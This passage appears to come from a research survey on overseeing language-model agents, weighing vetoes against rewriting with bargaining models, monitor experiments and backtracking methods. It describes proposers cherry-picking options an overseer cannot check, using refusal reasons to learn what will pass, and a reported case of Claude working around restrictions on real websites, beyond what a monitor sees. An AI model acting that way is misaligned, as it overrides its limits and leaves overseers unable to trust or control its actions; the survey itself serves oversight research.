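If the assistant knows the owner's ideal, extra rounds of offers change nothing, because it can keep offering €200. If it doesn't know, the owner may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies bargaining in which both sides are patient and the proposer can make any number of offers. In some equilibria, the proposer starts with high demands but soon compromises, and the veto-holder gets nearly her ideal unless it is extreme.

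In other equilibria, the proposer uses what it learns from refusals against the veto-holder. Suppose the owner's ideal is €100 with 25 percent probability and €180 otherwise. An offer of €200 would pass either way. If the assistant opened with €300, an owner whose ideal is €180 would refuse and wait for €200. But the assistant can open with slightly less than €60, which only an owner with the lower ideal accepts. A refusal then reveals the higher ideal, and the assistant can insist on €300, which this owner still prefers to nothing. On average, the assistant gets about €240. The theory doesn't determine which kind of equilibrium to expect.

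The owner can avoid most of these problems by committing to a rule in advance. If the assistant knows the owner will reject everything except €100, it will offer €100, because it prefers that to nothing. A person may find it hard to refuse €150 when the alternative is no advertising, but a program with a fixed limit will refuse it. This commitment makes a veto as effective as a power to amend, provided the owner can state the ideal as a rule and check whether an offer meets it.

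### Offers the overseer can't evaluate

An overseer often can't check an offer properly. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, November 2026) analyses a proposer that knows several workable options and submits only one. In its main example, an option of type x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and refusing is worth 0 to both. x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so 86 percent of options benefit both sides.

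If the responder can never evaluate the proposal, the proposer submits the option with the highest x. With K options, its average is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

This is 1.83 for three options and 2.08 for four. With four or more options, the responder loses on average by accepting, so it should refuse everything, even though a random option would have been good for both. This is best-of-n selection again, except that the proposer selects, using its own score.

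Suppose now that there are eight options and the responder can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. The risk of detection makes the proposer more careful, so it submits a mutually beneficial option about 84 percent of the time. But the responder accepts only 17 percent of the proposals she can't evaluate, because she can't tell which are mutually beneficial. Overall, she accepts 34 percent of proposals. The proposer gains 0.58 on average and the responder 0.10, compared with 0.90 and 1.03 if the option were picked at random.

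An overseer that can't judge a draft may therefore do better with a random one than with the proposer's favorite. Ali and colleagues also find that both sides can gain if the responder can evaluate more proposals, mainly because more good ones pass.

### Repeating what the overseer rejected

These models assume that proposers reason about what will pass. Language models sometimes do something much simpler and propose the same thing again.

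*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, August 2026) tested small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the record of the conversation contained a failed action and its error message, the probability that the model would repeat the action rose from 6 to 54 percent, measured over a fixed set of candidate actions. The wording of the action accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The models were largely copying text from the record, and the error message made little difference. For such models, a veto that leaves no trace in the record may work better than a visible one.

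Larger models also repeat themselves, but for a different reason. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) had three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters improve an agent by choosing one edit at a time from a list of 40. A program tested each edit and kept it if the agent's accuracy rose enough. Otherwise, it recorded the rejection where the model could see it. In 329 of 924 steps, the models chose an edit that they could see had already failed. Depending on the model, 28 to 63 percent of proposals repeated a test the program had already run.

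A simpler test would not have shown this. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of mostly randomly chosen rejected edits, the models picked one of those edits in only 5 of 180 cases. They had little reason to choose them, whereas the rejected edits in the loop were the models' own earlier choices. The models still favoured those earlier choices after the researchers deleted the history.

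Telling the models which edits had been rejected made them repeat those edits much less often. On a sample of 120 situations from the loops, the models repeated a rejected edit 30 percent of the time without this information. Adding a sentence that listed the edits already in use or rejected cut this to 9 percent, while listing the same edits without their status had little effect. Explicitly asking the models not to propose these edits lowered the rate to 3 percent, although this further drop could be due to chance. The rejections in this experiment came from an accuracy test, so the models may respond differently to an overseer that forbids an action. Software could also remove rejected edits from the available options, as adaptive rejection sampling does with tokens, but the researchers didn't test this.

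### Refusals with reasons

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) compared bare refusals with refusals that give reasons. Its monitor checks each action of a customer service agent against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In a bare refusal, the monitor reports only that the action didn't go ahead. In a refusal with reasons, it also names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. The results below are combined across five Qwen models, each run on 278 simulated conversations per condition.

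| | No monitor | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 | 48 |

Giving reasons for refusals reduced repetition and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. The effect on task completion is less certain, because the difference of two percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models completed more tasks when given reasons. The largest model completed fewer, but it received no refusals in most of the tasks it lost, so the reasons can't have caused those losses.

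The recovery rate looks low partly because many refused actions had no permissible version. Only 252 of 1,613 policy refusals were due to a wrong detail that an edit could fix, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, a program found an edit and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. The search ran afterwards, so the agents never received these edits. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. A monitor that made such edits itself would be doing more than vetoing.

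*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) measured the downsides of enforcement when the proposer makes full use of the reasons given for vetoes. A simple scripted program planned medical evacuations without knowing the rules on sharing patient records. If the monitor rejected the destination, the program tried another, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one and tried again.

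Without the monitor, the program delivered the record in all 400 simulated missions but broke the rules in 77 percent of them. With the monitor, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85 percent. It recovered in 248 of the 308 missions with a refusal, which took a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. In the other 60, no permissible destination was within reach. The program found a permissible solution whenever one existed, so the recovery rate of 80.5 percent measures how often the simulation offered one.

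A language model was less efficient. In a small test with Llama 3.2 3B, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission even when nobody was trying to mislead the model.

Giving reasons also carries a risk if the proposer has aims of its own. The advertising assistant can offer exactly €200 only because it knows the owner's ideal, and an owner who explains every refusal gives it that knowledge. The experiments provide little evidence on this risk. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether reasons help an attacker plan again and found no effect, but their sample was small. In the customer service experiment, a language model judged that the agent had broken the written policy in 6.5 percent of conversations with reasons and 5.6 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An overseer can reduce the risk by naming a requirement that any proposal must meet, such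 as the customer's confirmation, without revealing the worst offer it would accept.

### When nothing passes

A proposer can also get stuck. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (Ravisankar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Thumbtack, an American marketplace for local services, that writes lists of job preferences for 132 occupations. In each round, a language model changes the instructions for generating a list, and the system keeps the change only if the new list scores higher. Seven other model-based critics review the lists, each from a different point of view.

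In an early version, the critic that played a working professional had a veto. The loop stalled on occupations where this critic kept rejecting lists that the others liked. The developers replaced the veto with a penalty of at most 2.5 points on a 15-point scale, so a strong list can now pass despite the critic's objections. The critics still affect the outcome. On the judge's score alone, 125 of the 132 final lists would have met the approval threshold, but with the penalties only 47 did. A person also has to approve each list before it goes live.

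The lack of reasons for the vetoes may have contributed to the stall. In the current version, the model that makes the changes is shown which earlier changes failed, but it chooses the next one based on the judge's scores and the gaps in the list, not the critics' objections. If the early version worked the same way, the model had no direct way to learn what the professional wanted.

An agent that can act in the world may try to get around a veto instead of stalling. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A monitor's guarantee therefore covers only the actions that pass through it, and a refusal can make an agent more likely to try actions the monitor doesn't see.

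## What rewriting adds and what it risks

An overseer that can rewrite outputs doesn't depend on how the proposer responds to a refusal. If the assistant keeps drafting notes with the wrong sum, the overseer can change the sum to 480 and send the note. It can also release outputs the proposer would never produce and keep the good part of a flawed output. Both advantages depend on whether the overseer can write the correction and how often it gets the correction wrong.

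### What the case for rewriting assumes

An overseer that can rewrite outputs often needs only a fact to release something the proposer never would. The assistant has almost no chance of guessing a 20-digit account number, but the owner can copy it from a bank statement. Edit automata can likewise perform an action that an agent omits.

Keeping the good parts of an output can save a lot of work, but an overseer can get most of this saving without writing anything. In the earlier 1,000-step task, resampling only the bad steps reduced the number of steps generated from about 23 million to 1,010. A rewriting overseer would correct about 10 steps itself, which would save only 10 more draws.

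The usual argument for a veto is that recognising a good output is easier than producing one. Where that is true, some overseers will spot errors they can't fix, which weakens the assumption that the overseer can write the correction.

*CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a proposer gains from different kinds of criticism. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, correct the grammar of Chinese sentences. Their score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's edits that were right with the share of errors it fixed, with more weight on the first. The model scored 19.0 without a critic, 18.5 when a critic said only that an answer was incorrect and to try again, and 46.4 when a critic explained what was wrong. This last critic was another copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained on 253,223 examples. With an untrained copy as the critic, the model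 scored 15.9, which is lower than with no critic.

The trained critic often supplies the correction too, for example by advising the proposer to add "system" after "electronic registration". An overseer that gives such detailed reasons is close to one that rewrites outputs, and needs much of the same knowledge.

### Erasing a part and resampling it

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes RAIN, a method for erasing and resampling text. A model scores its own draft, rewinds to an earlier token if the score is too low, and writes a new continuation. Such methods can only refine what the base model already tends to write.

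Deciding when to rewind is difficult because judges are less reliable on unfinished text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) proposes value-guided backtracking. Let τ(y) be the final score of a finished text y, for example 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The goal is to release each text with probability proportional to p(y) × τ(y). As in value-filtered decoding, V is the average final score if the proposer continues from a given point without interference.

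A randomised token veto reaches this goal if it uses the exact V. It accepts each next token with a probability proportional to the V of the resulting text, which avoids the distortion that masks cause. If V is only estimated, small errors can add up. Suppose a proposer writes a letter by making 1,000 choices between a plain, a warm and a rude word, picking each equally often. Only letters without rude words are acceptable. If the estimate of V is 10 percent too high after every warm word, the token veto releases warm words 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 1,000 choices, this brings the total variation distance from the correct distribution to about 0.55.

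Value-guided backtracking lets the software delete the last token as well as add one. At each step, it chooses among these moves with probabilities proportional to the following weights, where V̂ is the estimate of V:

add token v: p(v | text so far) × V̂(text so far followed by v)

delete the last token: V̂(text so far)

(The software also does nothing half the time, which simplifies the mathematics.)

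Errors in V̂ do less damage here because adding a token and deleting it again have the same weight once both weights are multiplied by the probability of the text so far. That shared weight is p × V̂ for the longer text. In the long run, a random walk with this symmetry spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the moves that connect it to other points. A finished text has only one connection, to the same text without its last token. If the overseer uses the exact score for finished texts, that connection has weight p(y) × τ(y), so finished texts appear in the correct proportions even if the estimates for unfinished ones are wrong. When the estimate is too high after a warm word, the software adds that word too often but also deletes it too often.

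Backtracking also helps when the judge detects mistakes late. For example, if the judge detects a wrong sum only after the next word, a one-way token veto has already let the sum through, but a backtracking overseer can return to it.

Errors in V̂ still cost time. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed grows roughly as

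H² × (1 + ε)⁴

where H is the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, H² is a million, compared with 1,000 steps for a one-way veto. The walk may also stop at an unfinished text, so the basic version has to run up to about H times, although a refinement avoids this. Rejecting whole texts can be far slower still. If the final score is also only an estimate, no method can guarantee the correct proportions, but backtracking still keeps errors from building up with length.

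In one experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions. Backtracking and the one-way veto both released only valid tests, but backtracking came closer to the correct mix of lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the veto. In most of the experiments, this greater accuracy required more computation.

### Editing a poor output or starting again

Erasing only the last token is inefficient if the mistake is near the beginning. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, June 2026) extends backtracking to models that can fill gaps anywhere in a sequence. A learned judge guides which parts to erase, and the model fills them in again. In repairing sequences of mismatched brackets, this method succeeded 99 percent of the time with an average of 30 moves. The version that deletes only from the end succeeded 26 percent of the time with 128 moves.

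They also compared editing a rejected output with discarding it and starting again. A molecule or DNA sequence counted as a success if it scored in the top 5 percent of what the base model produces, and a protein counted if its predicted shape closely matched a required structure. Every method had the same maximum budget, equivalent to 16 fresh drafts. The last column gives the estimated number of independent drafts best-of-n would need to match editing's success rate, based on the base model's success rates of 3.2, 4.1 and 8.7 percent.

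| Task | Best of 16 fresh drafts | Backtracking from scratch | Editing a rejected output | Fresh drafts needed to match editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 41.0% | 90.6% | 92.5% | about 80 |
| DNA | 50.0% | 70.5% | 88.5% | about 52 |
| Proteins | 73.7% | 82.0% | 97.7% | about 42 |

The table shows the better of two versions of backtracking in each case. For molecules, nearly all the improvement came from backtracking itself, and starting from the rejected output added only 1.9 percentage points. For DNA and proteins, it added 18.0 and 15.7 points.

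Jeon and colleagues report that editing also took less computation than starting again, and generally took less the better the starting output was. However, the outputs they edited were already better than at least 60 percent of the base model's outputs, which gave editing an advantage. Backtracking doesn't always beat selection. On Sudoku puzzles, the simpler version of backtracking solved 92.0 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for best-of-16, although the other version solved all of them. None of the editing experiments used ordinary language.

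### Useful edits in rejected revisions

Rejecting a whole revision can also throw away good edits. *EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied this loss in agents that consult written instructions, called skills. In each round, a model proposes edits to the instructions, and the system adopts the revised version only if the agent then solves more validation tasks. If the system rejects the revision, it tests the edits separately by replaying the situations that prompted them, and saves those that still help.

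The system saved 96 edits in this way, and 70 of them later entered an accepted version. Some of those 70 may not have been useful, because the system adopts saved edits along with any later revision that passes. Better evidence comes from a test in which Zhou and colleagues stopped the system from carrying edits and evidence over between rounds. Success rates fell on all three benchmarks. The largest drop, from 89.7 to 85.5 percent, was on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps.

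An overseer can also veto individual edits without testing them. In the grammar experiment, Chang and colleagues sampled four critiques of the same answer, had the model revise the answer once for each critique, and kept only the edits that appeared in at least three revisions. The share of edits that were correct rose from 47.6 to 54.8 percent, while the share of errors fixed fell from 42.2 to 40.0 percent.

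When edits depend on each other, the overseer has to check the combined result as well as each edit. Suppose an invoice lists two lamps at 200 euros each and a total of 480 euros. Either raising the price per lamp to 240 euros or lowering the total to 400 euros makes the invoice consistent, but making both changes leaves it inconsistent.

### Rewriting against rejection for safety

Few studies compare rewriting with rejection for safety. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (July 2026) compared three ways of dealing with outputs that fail a check, with up to three tries for each. They had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer questions in areas such as law and finance, and scored the answers on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers, 426 fell below the pass mark.

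| Response to a failed answer | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on five fixable qualities | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Only the last row describes a rewriting overseer, because in the second row the original model still writes every word. The rewriter fixed nearly all the answers but made them 22 percent less useful than the originals, which had an average usefulness of 4.70. Feedback raised the pass rate with no measurable loss of usefulness, although it made some answers worse.

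This is weak evidence that rewriting prevents harm. Only 0.9 percent of all answers failed on safety, while 93 percent failed on transparency, which includes citing sources. The judge that guided the rewriter also graded its work, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases. The researchers built both the judge and the product they were testing. They also didn't equalise the amount of computation or test whether the safety-tuned model would have done as well by writing the answers from scratch.

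Verma and colleagues found that letting an agent revise its plan after a block made little difference. Checking each tool call before it took effect lowered the share of runs with an unsafe action from 10.6 to 7.7 percent. Adding revision lowered it to 7.1 percent, but this further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

Safety scores for revised text can also depend on the judge. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) describes a method that revises risky tokens as a model generates text. In one setting, a variant of the method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 51.7 to 42.7 percent according to one judge but raised it from 66.0 to 69.0 percent according to another. Judges may disagree more when revision makes the text less fluent.

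Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, did compare methods at equal token counts, but on mathematics problems. Mirzaei tested seven methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one, Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer three times. None of the seven was reliably better than drawing independent answers and releasing the most common one, which a veto-only overseer could also do.

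Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer, was no more accurate than a single unrevised answer in all six combinations of model and problem set. With the largest model, both solved 66.7 percent of a sample of competition problems, but the single answer used a fifth of the tokens. Choosing the most common of several sampled answers solved 73.0 percent.

These models had to find their own mistakes. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) notes that such self-correction often fails, and contrasts it with methods that give the model the results of running its code or using other tools. The trained grammar critic also supplied knowledge that the proposer lacked. With that critic, Chang and colleagues' full system scored 61.7 on one test set while generating about four times as many tokens as a single answer. A competing system scored 61.3 with one output and 65.0 when it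 picked the best of 16. Selection scored higher but probably used more computation. An overseer also can't always select the most common answer, because some outputs, such as letters to a customer, are unlikely to be identical.

### A rewriter with a veto over it

A system can let one model rewrite and give another a veto over the result. *PaperJury* (Wang, An et al., June 2026) tested such a design on 12 computer science papers. Models look for problems in a paper and draft edits, and a series of checks can block each edit, for example if it goes beyond its intended passage, changes the paper's main claims or breaks cross-references. The researchers compared this system with one that rewrites freely and one in which a language model decides what to change and when to stop. Experts judged which edits were unsafe, for example because they silently changed a claim.

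| System | Edits made | Unsafe edits | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting | 254 | 61 | 24.0% |
| Language model as judge | 172 | 19 | 11.0% |
| Edits with checks | 161 | 4 | 2.5% |

The free rewriter made the most edits and did the most damage. It also made more safe edits than the checked system (193 compared with 157), but the table doesn't show how many of these improved the paper.

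The checks blocked 33 of the 194 proposed edits (17 percent). When Wang and colleagues removed the checks in a test on six of the papers, the share of unsafe edits rose from 2.9 to 18.1 percent. If that rate held for all 12 papers, about 35 of the 194 proposed edits were unsafe. Only 4 of these got through, so nearly all the blocks would have been justified.

*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's policy assistant that automatically corrects minor violations in a draft answer and rejects the draft if a violation is major. Correcting only minor violations limits the harm a wrong correction can do, provided the system can tell minor violations from major ones.

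If a rewriter writes every output and another overseer can only veto it, the rewriter is in effect the proposer, and the earlier results about vetoes apply with the rewriter's distribution in place of p. The system can release only what the rewriter can write and the vetoing overseer accepts, and the errors that get out are those the rewriter makes and the vetoing overseer misses. For example, the earlier rewriter types 4,800 euros instead of 480 once in 1,000 payments. If the vetoing overseer misses 5 percent of these errors, one payment in 20,000 goes out with the wrong sum, far more than the assistant's one in a billion.

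The owner could instead call on the rewriter only after R of the assistant's attempts have failed. Let φ be the share of requests for which this happens, r(A) the probability that the rewriter then writes something in the set A, and m the probability that the vetoing overseer accepts such an output. If the system abstains when the rewriter's output fails too, then

P(the released output is in A) ≤ R × p(A) + φ × r(A) × m

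With ten attempts, a φ of 2 percent and the same error rates as before, the first term is one in 100 million and the second is one in a million. The rewriter accounts for nearly all of the risk, even though it handles only one request in 50. The real risk may be higher, because the requests that reach the rewriter are likely to be the hard ones.

The value of m also depends on who holds the veto. A judge that can't recognise an error can't reliably block it, and letting the judge edit doesn't necessarily help, because the cryptographic limits on filters also apply to some filters that can edit. The problem is worst when one model both writes and judges. Mirzaei tested a method in which a model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model approved all of its answers, although 26 percent were wrong on the easier problem set and 54 percent on the harder one. Wang and colleagues'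 system uses ordinary software for some of its checks, such as whether an edited paper still compiles. Such software doesn't share a language model's blind spots.
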